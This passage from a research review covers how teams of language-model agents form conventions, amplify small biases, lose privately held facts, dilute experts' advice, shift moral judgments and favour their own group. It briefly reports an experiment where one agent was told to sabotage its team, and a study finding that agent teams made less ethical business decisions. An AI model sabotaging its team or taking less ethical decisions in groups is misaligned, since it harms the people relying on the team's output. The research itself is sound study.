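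The direction of a group's preference also depends on the model. Single agents had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his" in all four models, but Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Llama groups were the most extreme, choosing the same word in almost every run for each pair. GPT-4o groups had only mild biases at this group size.

Either word earns the same points, so no single run of the game contains an error. The bias appears only across many runs, when groups settle on one word more often than the other. Settling on "gay" as a label is not evidence of how the agents would treat gay people.

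### Why large groups are predictable

Larger groups settled more often on the same word of a pair. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", 60% of agreements were on "African" in groups of 3 agents, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. Each combination of model and word pair had a threshold size above which every group that reached agreement chose the favoured word. This threshold ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

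Luck explains most of this. If 24 neutral agents make their first choices, the share that picks a given word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. This is more than the six-point leaning towards M that Llama's memory produced by the third meeting, so early chance differences can easily decide the game. Among 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a percentage point, so even a weak leaning determines the outcome. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise reports that larger populations suppress random drift in naming games.

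Group size can therefore determine what kind of bias appears. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" occurred only in groups of six or more. In smaller groups, the first few choices had enough influence to preserve the original preference.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the game with an equation that leaves out chance altogether:

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij\to k}\,s_i\,s_j\;-\;s_k$$

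Here $s_k$ is the share of agents that have memory $k$, and $P_{ij\to k}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The product $s_i s_j$ is the chance of such a meeting, so the sum over all pairs gives the rate at which agents acquire memory $k$. The term $-s_k$ gives the rate at which they lose it, because every meeting changes what they remember. This is a mean-field equation, meaning each agent in effect meets the population average.

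Every agent starts with an empty memory. If the agents are neutral between the two words, then among those that have met one partner, a quarter remember matching on the first word, a quarter remember matching on the second, and half remember failing to match. The model's responses to these memories determine the shares at the next step, and the process repeats. The same starting point always leads to the same result, which is why large groups are so predictable.

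Usually, every agent ends up remembering only the same single word. This state is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the favoured word is stable, and sometimes agreement on the other word is too. When both are stable, the favoured word wins because more starting points lead to it. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither is stable, so large groups never agree.

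Most other groups agreed, whatever their size, while De Marzo and colleagues found that most models had a maximum group size for reaching agreement. The results differ partly because an agent in the naming game responds to its own five meetings, so its prompt doesn't change as the group grows. Flint and colleagues also used an easier criterion, counting a group as having agreed once 98% of recent meetings produced a match, whereas De Marzo and colleagues required every agent to hold the same opinion.

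In both the equation and the main simulations, any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the stored probabilities to study networks in which each agent meets only its neighbours.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a letter, it normally keeps using it indefinitely. To test how firmly groups hold to their choice, Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest share of the group that such a minority must make up for everyone else to switch. Below that share, the group stays mixed because the committed agents never switch.

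It took a larger number of committed agents to overturn the letter that groups tended to choose on their own than to overturn the other letter. This may be because, as the table of memories shows, Llama 3.1 gives up Q 94% of the time after a match and then a failure, but M only 84% of the time. When Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 groups in full agreement on the less favored letter, the groups drifted to the favored one without any committed agents.

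The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to a majority of 67% with Llama 2. For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted only switches within a fixed time, so a smaller group might succeed if it persisted longer.

In a laboratory experiment with people, a minority had to make up about 25% of the group to overturn a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and estimated this threshold for seven of them. None of the seven fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. Two switched at 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two other models, no minority tested could overturn the convention. Language models, like people, can therefore abandon a convention when a large enough minority opposes it, but the size needed differs, so human experiments are a poor guide to how easily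 a few agents could take over a team.

### Bias, conformity and noise in debates

Most agent teams don't play naming games. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models how a slight individual bias grows when agents debate a question over several rounds. For two options, and in simplified notation, the equation is

$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{c\,m_t+h}{T}\right)+\text{noise}$$

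Here $m_t$ is the group's average opinion in round $t$, from −1 to 1, and $h$ is the bias of a single agent. Conformity, $c$, combines how strongly an agent responds to each peer with how many peers it sees. $T$ is the temperature, or the randomness of the model's choices. The ratio $c/T$ has the same role as the majority force in the previous section, and a small leaning again turns into near-agreement once the ratio exceeds about 1. The noise term represents chance differences between small groups, which make this transition gradual.

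Suppose that $c$ is 1 and $h$ is 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, 60% of agents choose the favoured option before they see one another's answers. Over the next three rounds, this share rises to 77%, 93% and 98%. At a temperature of 1.5, it starts at 53% and never gets much above 60%. The individual bias is the same in both cases, but at the higher temperature, the agents' choices are too random for conformity to build a large majority.

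Okawa tested eleven models on two tasks without right answers. In one, the agents chose between the symbols O and I, and in the other, they decided whether Jane or John should get a job such as coordinating security or arranging food. She could also add a leaning of known strength by making one answer slightly more likely. Much as the equation predicts, even weak leanings led to near-complete agreement within a few rounds at low temperatures, while the groups stayed divided at high temperatures.

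Some of this agreement would occur without debate, because a low temperature also makes each agent more likely to pick its own favourite. In the example, an agent on its own would choose the favoured option 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Only the growth in agreement from one round to the next is evidence of interaction. When Okawa fitted the equation to the debates about Jane and John, the GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they tended to move away from their peers. Yet groups running on GPT-4.1 Nano agreed almost completely at low temperatures, probably because each agent started with the same leaning.

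Okawa found similar patterns in more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed ways to invest $10,000, and at a temperature of 0.1 they converged within one or two rounds on portfolios concentrated in US assets. Groups of six judges compared answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and converged on favouring their own model's answers. Bias was lower and performance better at higher temperatures. The investment result is weak evidence of harm because Okawa measured returns over only about five weeks, and US companies make up so much of the world market that some concentration is reasonable.

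### Whether mixed teams are less biased

If agents on the same model share a bias, combining different models should weaken it. In the equation, each model switches from one option to the other at a different point, so a mixed team's average response is more gradual than any single model's. One model may not yet have moved towards the majority when another already has.

Okawa compared teams that each ran on one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) with a team that mixed all three, while varying the leaning she added. Final opinions ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model teams and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed team. The share of votes for the first option ranged from 15% to 75% in the single-model teams and from 25% to 60% in the mixed team.

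This is what the theory predicts, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The wider range combines three kinds of team with different biases, while the narrower one describes a single team. An average of three curves never goes beyond the most extreme one, so some narrowing would occur even if the models ignored one another. In the realistic tasks, Okawa mixed agents with different temperatures, not different models. These teams had less bias and performed better than single-temperature teams, but this doesn't show what mixing models would add.

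Mixing models may also just change which model's preference wins. In naming games with mixed teams from seven model families, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models more consistently repeated whatever was most common in their memory, and the others gradually adopted it. This is compatible with the debate result, because a high-temperature debate can end with the team still divided, while the naming game rewards agents for matching until one word wins. A mixed team that has to agree may therefore end up with the bias of the model that repeats its choice most consistently.

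### How much of this comes from training

Simple programs can also agree on a word. In the minimal naming game, which uses no language model and no human text, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list. If the listener has that word too, both delete all their other words, and if not, the listener adds it. The population reaches agreement, and if every agent slightly prefers one word, large populations always settle on it. So agents can reach agreement and amplify a slight preference without having learned anything from people.

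Flint and colleagues know of no standard version of the naming game that produces creation or reversal. Both require agents to respond unequally to mirrored memories. This inequality needn't involve language, since a programmer could write the probabilities in the table above into a simple program and get the same preference for M. In these experiments, though, it came from something in the models' training.

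The models' training data may have included descriptions of the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may simply be reproducing published findings. They add that people can do this too, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in such games more often than others do.

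In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers report that when they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. Agents that expect a single partner and stick to their first success would make agreement across the group harder, because different pairs would stick to different letters. They also cite the committed minorities and the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned an agreed letter without outside pressure. A model acting out the textbook result should have kept the letter.

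Prior knowledge could well explain why agents repeat a letter that has worked, but it can't easily explain why M beats Q, since that isn't in any textbook. Even if the models didn't learn this from leaked research results, it could still come from their training. Ashery and colleagues also found collective bias in models without fine-tuning, which points to pretraining. It is unknown whether the models picked up the inequality from human habits or from something accidental, such as how often each letter follows another in text. The wording of the prompt may also matter. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) warns that any choice of wording can introduce its own bias.

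It is easier to see how human text could influence the choice when the options are words like "White" and "African". Flint and colleagues suspect that single agents' leanings reflect patterns in the pretraining data, fine-tuning and the prompt, but they couldn't separate these influences. The winning options included "African", "gay" and "Mexican", so the groups' choices don't look like simple copies of prejudice. Fine-tuning against discrimination might have pushed the models in this direction, in which case they inherited the leaning from human judgments, though not from the biases that people usually worry about.

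The collective bias is therefore partly inherited and partly developed by the group. Interaction makes one option win, and the responses that the models learned in training influence which one. The group's preference is new in that no agent has it at the start, but Flint and colleagues could predict it from one model's responses to 1,365 situations, without having any models interact.

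## What group discussion loses and what it hardens

Agents in the naming game can exchange only a word. When agents can also exchange facts and reasons, a team should be able to outperform its best member, because each agent may know something the others don't. Discussion sometimes improves a team's answers, but agents also leave out facts that only they know, weaken expert advice, and sometimes become more willing to accept a choice than they were alone.

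### Facts that only one agent knows

Suppose three agents have to choose between A and B. A has three merits, which all the agents know. B has four merits. All the agents know one of them, and each agent also knows a different one of the other three. Every agent therefore knows three merits of A and two of B, and prefers A. They can find out that B is better only by pooling their facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile and have used it to study human groups since 1985.

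Voting can't solve the problem, because all three agents would vote for A. Discussion can, but it favours facts that everyone already knows. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, the chance that at least one of the three mentions a particular merit of A is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A merit of B that only one agent knows has a 30% chance of coming up. An agent will prefer B only if it hears both of the merits it was missing, and the chance of that is 0.3², or 9%. People, language models and simple programs that mention facts at random would all tend to choose A, so a hidden profile can mislead a group without any inherited bias.

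In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave such tasks to people and language models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so the bridge to West City and the tunnel to East Town look safer. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream will release water within a minute. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. But a leader who knows only one of them has no obvious reason to mention it, because it means very little without the others.

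On three tasks of this kind, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 agents with 24 groups of four people:

| Group members | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but discussion recovered less of what its agents were missing, closing about a third of the gap compared with about half for people. The human figures are not very stable, though. In the 2025 preprint of the study, people did slightly worse after discussion (15.6%) than before (19.8%).

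The preprint also tested GPT-4.1 and five other models on nine tasks. Discussion significantly improved accuracy in 22 of the 54 combinations of model and task, but single agents with all the facts did significantly better than the groups in 47. The 2026 version expanded the test to 15 models and 65 tasks. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

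GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with their own share. This selection guaranteed a large gap between the two conditions before discussion, at least for GPT-4.1. But the tasks weren't selected by accuracy after discussion, so the low accuracy there is a real finding. It describes a hard case, because the shared facts always point to a wrong option, while in most ordinary work they would probably point to the right one.

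The set-up also made sharing harder than it needed to be. Agents were asked to keep each message to one or two sentences and weren't told that the others had different facts. Li and colleagues report that agents could use the facts once someone had disclosed them, and that a simple structured way of communicating raised accuracy substantially. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that telling a team who knows what can help. Their agents ranked four candidates in a student election, and each had private facts about one candidate. The team's error was 66% larger than that of a single agent with all the facts when the agents didn't know how the facts were divided, and 17% larger when they did. These averages come from only 30 runs each, and telling agents who knew what barely helped on two other tasks.

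In the preprint, the agents did especially badly when the argument against the right option mentioned vulnerable people, such as the elderly and children. People did better than the models on the North Hill task. Fine-tuning may also contribute by making the models give too much weight to reasons that sound considerate, but the experiment didn't test this.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1 agents do better when they argue. They used five versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to cooperate and seek consensus to an instruction to oppose every claim. The share of agents that ended up right rose from 17.8% with the most cooperative version to 33.9% with the most hostile, but the share of groups with a right majority fell from a peak of 20% to zero. They conclude in the preprint that contradiction improves individual judgment but reduces agreement.

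The most hostile agents may simply have spread their answers across the three options because the prompt told them to disagree. Agents that picked at random would be right 33% of the time. In groups of four such agents, at least three would be right 11% of the time, and the hostile agents never reached that rate. The 2026 version of the study reports that the failures persisted across prompting strategies, so there is little reason to expect that arguing will make agents share what they know.

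### Experts and compromise

When one agent knows much more than the others, a team often does best to follow it. Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams do this with two survival exercises from psychology, in which a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the total number of places by which items are out of position. In each exercise, they gave one agent the reasoning behind the correct ranking, which comes from NASA or the US Coast Guard. They also ran the student election with one agent holding all the hidden facts.

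| Task | One expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one expert, not named | Team with one expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion did not in itself make the results worse. The error grew when ordinary agents replaced three of the experts. In the survival exercises, telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference, even though the agents had instructions to adopt the expert's whole ranking as a baseline and avoid compromising.

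The agents compromised anyway. In one discussion, the expert refused to rank a portable heater higher, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point and then suggested eighth place as a middle position. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place. The expert puts it there, the other three put it in 7th, and the team settles on 10th. The compromise reduces the other three agents' error from six places to three but increases the expert's from zero to three. This is why a team can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one, as these teams did.

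Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify the agents' behavior in each discussion. On the moon task, the gap between team and expert tended to be larger when agents compromised more (a correlation of 0.55) and smaller when they deferred more to the expert (−0.44). The correlations were stronger for the student election, while those for the yacht fire were in the same direction but not significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the gap, because an expert's weaker arguments might lead to both more compromise and a worse result.

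The rule for combining answers also limited the expert's influence. After four rounds of discussion, each agent gave a final answer and the majority decided, with ties broken at random. The expert had one vote in four, so the team could match it only if other agents adopted its ranking. Pappu and colleagues used an automatic method to search for a better prompt, and it produced an instruction to copy the expert exactly. With that prompt, the team's error on the moon task was still 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert.

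Pappu and colleagues cite several older experiments in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was. If those results hold, the agents' failure to do the same is not a copy of a human failure. But these exercises didn't compare people and models directly, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that are now old. Pappu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for agreeableness encourages compromise, but they didn't compare fine-tuned models with pretrained ones.

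Compromise is sensible when an agent doesn't know whose ranking is best, because averaging limits the damage from a bad one. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's results hardly suffered. Averaging can therefore weaken a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. Larger teams also lost more of the expert's knowledge, as would happen if each new member pulled the answer a little closer to the average.

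### Putting more into a failing course

Discussion could also make a team stick with a bad decision. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for it in o4-mini, an OpenAI model, using a business exercise that Barry Staw designed in 1976. The model plays a finance executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions. It then learns how that division did over the next five years and splits another $20 million between the two.

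In Staw's experiment, people gave the most money to the chosen division when it had done badly and they were responsible for choosing it. o4-mini did the opposite when it decided alone. When it had made the first investment itself, it gave the division an average of $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first investment, it gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. Its training data surely included descriptions of people putting more money into failing investments, but o4-mini did not reproduce that behavior here.

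Barkett and colleagues then had two o4-mini agents discuss the second investment over three rounds of messages, always after bad results. When the agents were peers and decided jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one agent was a vice-president who made the decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). Taken at face value, these results show discussion creating a bias that a single agent lacks.

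However, the paper gives no rule for counting a trial as escalation, and judging by its own figures, the labels for escalation and non-escalation may be reversed. It states that each condition would have had about 68 escalations if the type of hierarchy had made no difference. With 364 escalations in total, the figure should be about 182. The stated 68 is half of the 136 trials that did not count as escalation. If the labels are reversed, peers escalated in only 0.8% of trials and hierarchies in 53.8%, the opposite of the reported result.

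The reported allocations don't show whether peers escalate almost always or almost never. The average share that went to consumer products, one of the two divisions, is given as 0.462 for hierarchies and 0.992 for peers, the same as the escalation rates. The overall average is given as 0.487, which is impossible if both of those figures are right, since the two conditions were almost the same size. The paper's discussion also lists this experiment among those in which the model behaved rationally, then describes its result as perhaps the most concerning. Someone would have to rescore the trials to resolve the question.

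A final experiment shows that o4-mini can escalate without any discussion. The prompt cast a single agent as an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, owned stock options tied to it, was getting divorced, and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the agent gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in more than 97% of trials. As with the biased doctors in the first section, much of this came from the prompt. An executive with these stock options may also gain from supporting the division, so the choice could reflect self-interest rather than an error about past costs. All four experiments used o4-mini, so other models may behave differently.

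### Groupthink and polarisation

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in a 1972 book about foreign-policy disasters. It describes groups in which the wish to agree crowds out the search for problems. Researchers usually study it through related effects that are easier to measure. One is group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose six agents rate a risky plan at 5 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral. They have polarised if they end up at 6, but have only reached agreement if they all end up at 5. Another related effect is the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority stop speaking, so the majority looks larger than it is.

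*GILCID* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses five measures to test groups of language-model agents for groupthink and three associated effects: polarisation, the spiral of silence, and pressure to conform. It reports that discussion systematically shifted both the groups' decisions and the positions agents expressed, in ways that resemble human groupthink. Task type, group size and the presence of authority all influenced these dynamics. Lin, Yan and colleagues also propose two ways to reduce the harm without retraining the models.

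The resemblance can't extend to every cause. The usual explanation for the spiral of silence is that people fear isolation, and in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) ask whether statistical text generation can produce the same pattern without that fear. It plausibly could, because agents respond to the transcript of the discussion. When one agent stops objecting, the transcript contains fewer objections, so the next agent reads a more one-sided text and is more likely to continue it in the same direction.

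*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, analyzes more than 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics. Agents instructed at the start to be centrists took up particular positions over time. The other debaters may have influenced them, but a model may also drift back to its own leanings as the instruction gets further back in the conversation. Telling these explanations apart would require centrist agents that write about the same topic for as long without other debaters.

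### Moral judgments in groups

Psychologists have found that groups are more willing than individuals to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same shift in language models. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, first rated alone how acceptable such actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

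Groups gave higher ratings than single agents when the harm was direct, as in pushing someone to their death to save five others. On average, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8. For example, if a single agent rated an action above 4 in 30% of cases, agents in a group would do so in about 44%. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch that kills one person instead of several. All six models gave higher ratings to direct harm in groups, though for GPT-4.1 the increase was significant only in groups of three.

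Counting votes can't explain this result, because each agent's own rating changed, and averaging the ratings of agents that had no contact wouldn't change them. Something about the discussion must have changed the ratings, but it may not be the presence of other agents. Keshmirian and colleagues describe no control in which a single agent reconsidered its own answer for six rounds. Perhaps any long reasoning about costs and benefits makes a model more willing to accept harm, regardless of which agent writes it.

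The shift may also have a different cause in models than in people. One study attributed the human shift to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed all the models together, but individual models differed. Groups running on GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best outcome. Another proposed explanation is that groups become more impartial, giving strangers' interests as much weight as those of people close to them. The evidence for this is contradictory, because the paper's text reports a significant overall increase in impartiality, while its results for individual models show a significant decrease in three and no significant change in the others. Willingness to cause harm for a greater good rose in five of the six models.

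None of this is clearly a bias, since philosophers disagree about whether pushing the person is wrong. But the models are inconsistent, because the same model judges the same action differently depending on whether it has talked to copies of itself. Developers therefore can't tell how a team will judge by testing one agent. A study by Anthropic and the MATS Program likewise found that agent teams made less ethical business decisions than single agents, according to UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams*.

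### When discussion improves answers

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from the same study that found teams holding their experts back. Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Some of these models were much stronger than those in the survival exercises. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives the score of an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member does.

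| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

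Discussion beat a vote among the same models on all five benchmarks. The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5 alone got 29% right, while its three teammates each got between 12.5% and 15%. In a vote, the weaker models usually outnumbered GPT-5, and the team got 14%. After discussion, the team got 28%, nearly as much as GPT-5 alone. Another method, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own before voting, also beat the plain vote on every benchmark, by 4 to 12 points.

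The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% comes from teams that don't know who their expert is, although the abstract applies it to teams that do. The loss is measured against the ideal team. Compared with the best single model, these teams lost only one or two points on four of the benchmarks, though they lost about ten on MATH-500. When Pappu and colleagues named the best agent for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks. But they still fell 4% to 24% short of the ideal team, which they could have matched by copying the named agent.

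Pappu and colleagues cite a less favourable 2025 study, in which voting produced nearly all the gains attributed to debate. The results may differ because many debate experiments use copies of the same model, which can learn less from one another than a weaker model can learn from GPT-5.

A simple model shows what has to happen for discussion to help. Let $s$ be the share of agents with the right answer. In each round, every agent compares its answer with that of one other agent, chosen at random. If one is right and the other wrong, the agent ends up with the right answer with probability $q$. The new share is then

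$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,q$$

When $q$ is 0.5, right and wrong answers win equally often, so the share of agents with the right answer stays the same on average. Suppose 40% of the agents are right at the start. If $q$ is 0.7, the share rises to 50%, 60% and 69% over three rounds. If $q$ is 0.4, it falls to 35%, 31% and 26%. When no agent starts with the right answer, the share stays at zero whatever $q$ is, although real agents can sometimes work out an answer together that none of them had.

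The value of $q$ depends largely on whether agents can recognise a right answer, which psychologists call demonstrability. A correct solution to an equation is easy to check, so one agent can convince three others. In the survival exercises, the others have little more than the expert's word that a heater is useless on the moon. Recognising a right answer also takes some ability. On MATH-500, the team's two weakest members got only 33.5% and 37.5% right alone, and may have been unable to tell a good solution from a bad one. This could explain why discussion added just two points there, even though the answers were checkable in principle.

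In a hidden profile, everyone can confirm the arguments for the wrong option, so $q$ starts out low and rises only when the agents share the missing facts. Good results on exam questions, such as mathematics problems, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle a decision that depends on what each agent happens to know.

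## Favouring one's own group or one's own output

An agent can give a message more or less weight depending on who sent it. In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate a text higher because that model, or a similar one, wrote it. Favouritism requires some sign of who belongs to which group, but self-preference can arise from the text alone.

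### Arbitrary groups

In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided people into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant divided resources between two others, one from each group, knowing nothing else about them. Participants gained nothing either way, yet they tended to give more to the member of their own group. Social identity theory, which *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) summarises, holds that people favour their own group once the boundary between groups is noticeable, even if it is meaningless.

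In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. At each of 500 turns, the software paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise, or gossip about someone else. Every agent had a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. For example, a compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral reply changed nothing. The agents saw their own scores, so early friendliness could encourage more friendliness.

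Lee ran each condition 20 times on each of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When the prompts hid the partner's group, agents trusted both groups about equally. When the prompts showed it, all six models trusted their own group more, by 0.014 (OLMo 2) to 0.100 (Qwen3). In one pair of turns, a Qwen3 agent trusted two partners equally but complimented the one from its own group and gave the other a neutral greeting.

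Although 0.8 usually counts as large, Lee's standardised effect sizes of 0.84 to 4.52 don't show that the favouritism was strong. Lee divided the average change by how much it varied between runs, so these figures measure how consistent the favouritism was. Even Qwen3's gap of 0.100 is smaller than the effect of one compliment. However, 500 turns among 20 agents give each pair fewer than three meetings on average, and the gap was still growing when the runs ended.

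An audit that only counts how often an agent takes each action could miss this favouritism. Showing the labels changed the overall frequency of each action by at most 0.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1, and no model criticised or gossiped more. Yet Llama complimented members of its own group 11.9 points more often than outsiders. Suppose an agent meets both groups equally often, and compliments its own group 91% of the time and the other 79%. Overall, 85% of its actions are compliments, the same as for an agent that compliments both groups 85% of the time. An auditor can find the favouritism by checking the log for who received each action.

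Limiting how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances narrowed the gap in all six models, although a well-known theory of human conflict predicts more hostility when resources are scarce. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because the software replaced friendly actions over the limit with neutral ones.

Lee concludes that the models absorbed group favouritism from human text. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't vary the training text and it left out pretrained models, which couldn't reliably produce the required output format.

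### Copying the group's habits

A second 2026 study by Lee is closer to Tajfel's task. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), the agents in Lee's study made a single allocation, gave up nothing by doing so, and favoured their own group. Chen tested whether this favouritism persists when agents lose something by giving. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds, and in each round every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In the decisions that followed, Chen scored favouritism as the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other. In one version of the task the agents had to give all the points away, and in the other they could keep some.

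| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, agent can keep points | Added by ten rounds of play, agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Chen concludes that the label alone has little effect once agents can keep points for themselves. This is probably too strong, because the score is the gap between what an agent gives each group, and that gap also shrinks when the agent gives less away. In one check, agents kept about four of their ten points and split the other six roughly 4.3 to 1.7 in favour of their own group, a gap of about 2.6. Their own group therefore received 72% of what they gave away. When agents could not keep points, GPT-4.1 mini scored 6.23, which corresponds to 81%.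 After ten rounds of play, most models kept fewer than three points, which left more to give away and so inflates the effect of history. Tajfel's participants could not keep points for themselves either, so the version without that option is the closer match to the human experiment.

Chen's scripted histories are more convincing. GPT-4.1 favoured its own group by 6.4 points when both groups had favoured their own members in the script, but by only 0.8 when everyone had split evenly. When its own group had favoured the other group, GPT-4.1 also favoured the other group, by 6.4 points. All 18 models in the study favoured the other group in this condition, which is hard to explain by a fixed loyalty to one's own side. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models also gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a member of their own group who had been stingy.

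GPT-6 Astra looked fair in live games because every agent opened with an even split, so there was no favouritism to copy. After a script in which both groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points, though it readily copied generosity towards outsiders.

Much of this favouritism is therefore conformity to what the group has done. Conformity can't explain the first few choices, though, because agents have nothing to copy yet. In live games, the label probably biases those choices and conformity then amplifies the bias, much as a small bias grew into a convention in the naming game. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed a clear effect with every wording.

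### Favouritism without human text

Simple agents can also favour their own group. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that started with no knowledge and learned only from images and rewards. They developed biases based on arbitrary colours because they came to associate the familiar colour with reward. Good experiences could undo the bias, but more slowly than it had formed. *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code* reports simulations by Gray, Rand and colleagues in which the agents had no distinguishing features. Reciprocity and transitivity (roughly, returning favours and treating a friend's friend as a friend) were enough to produce groups whose members cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders.

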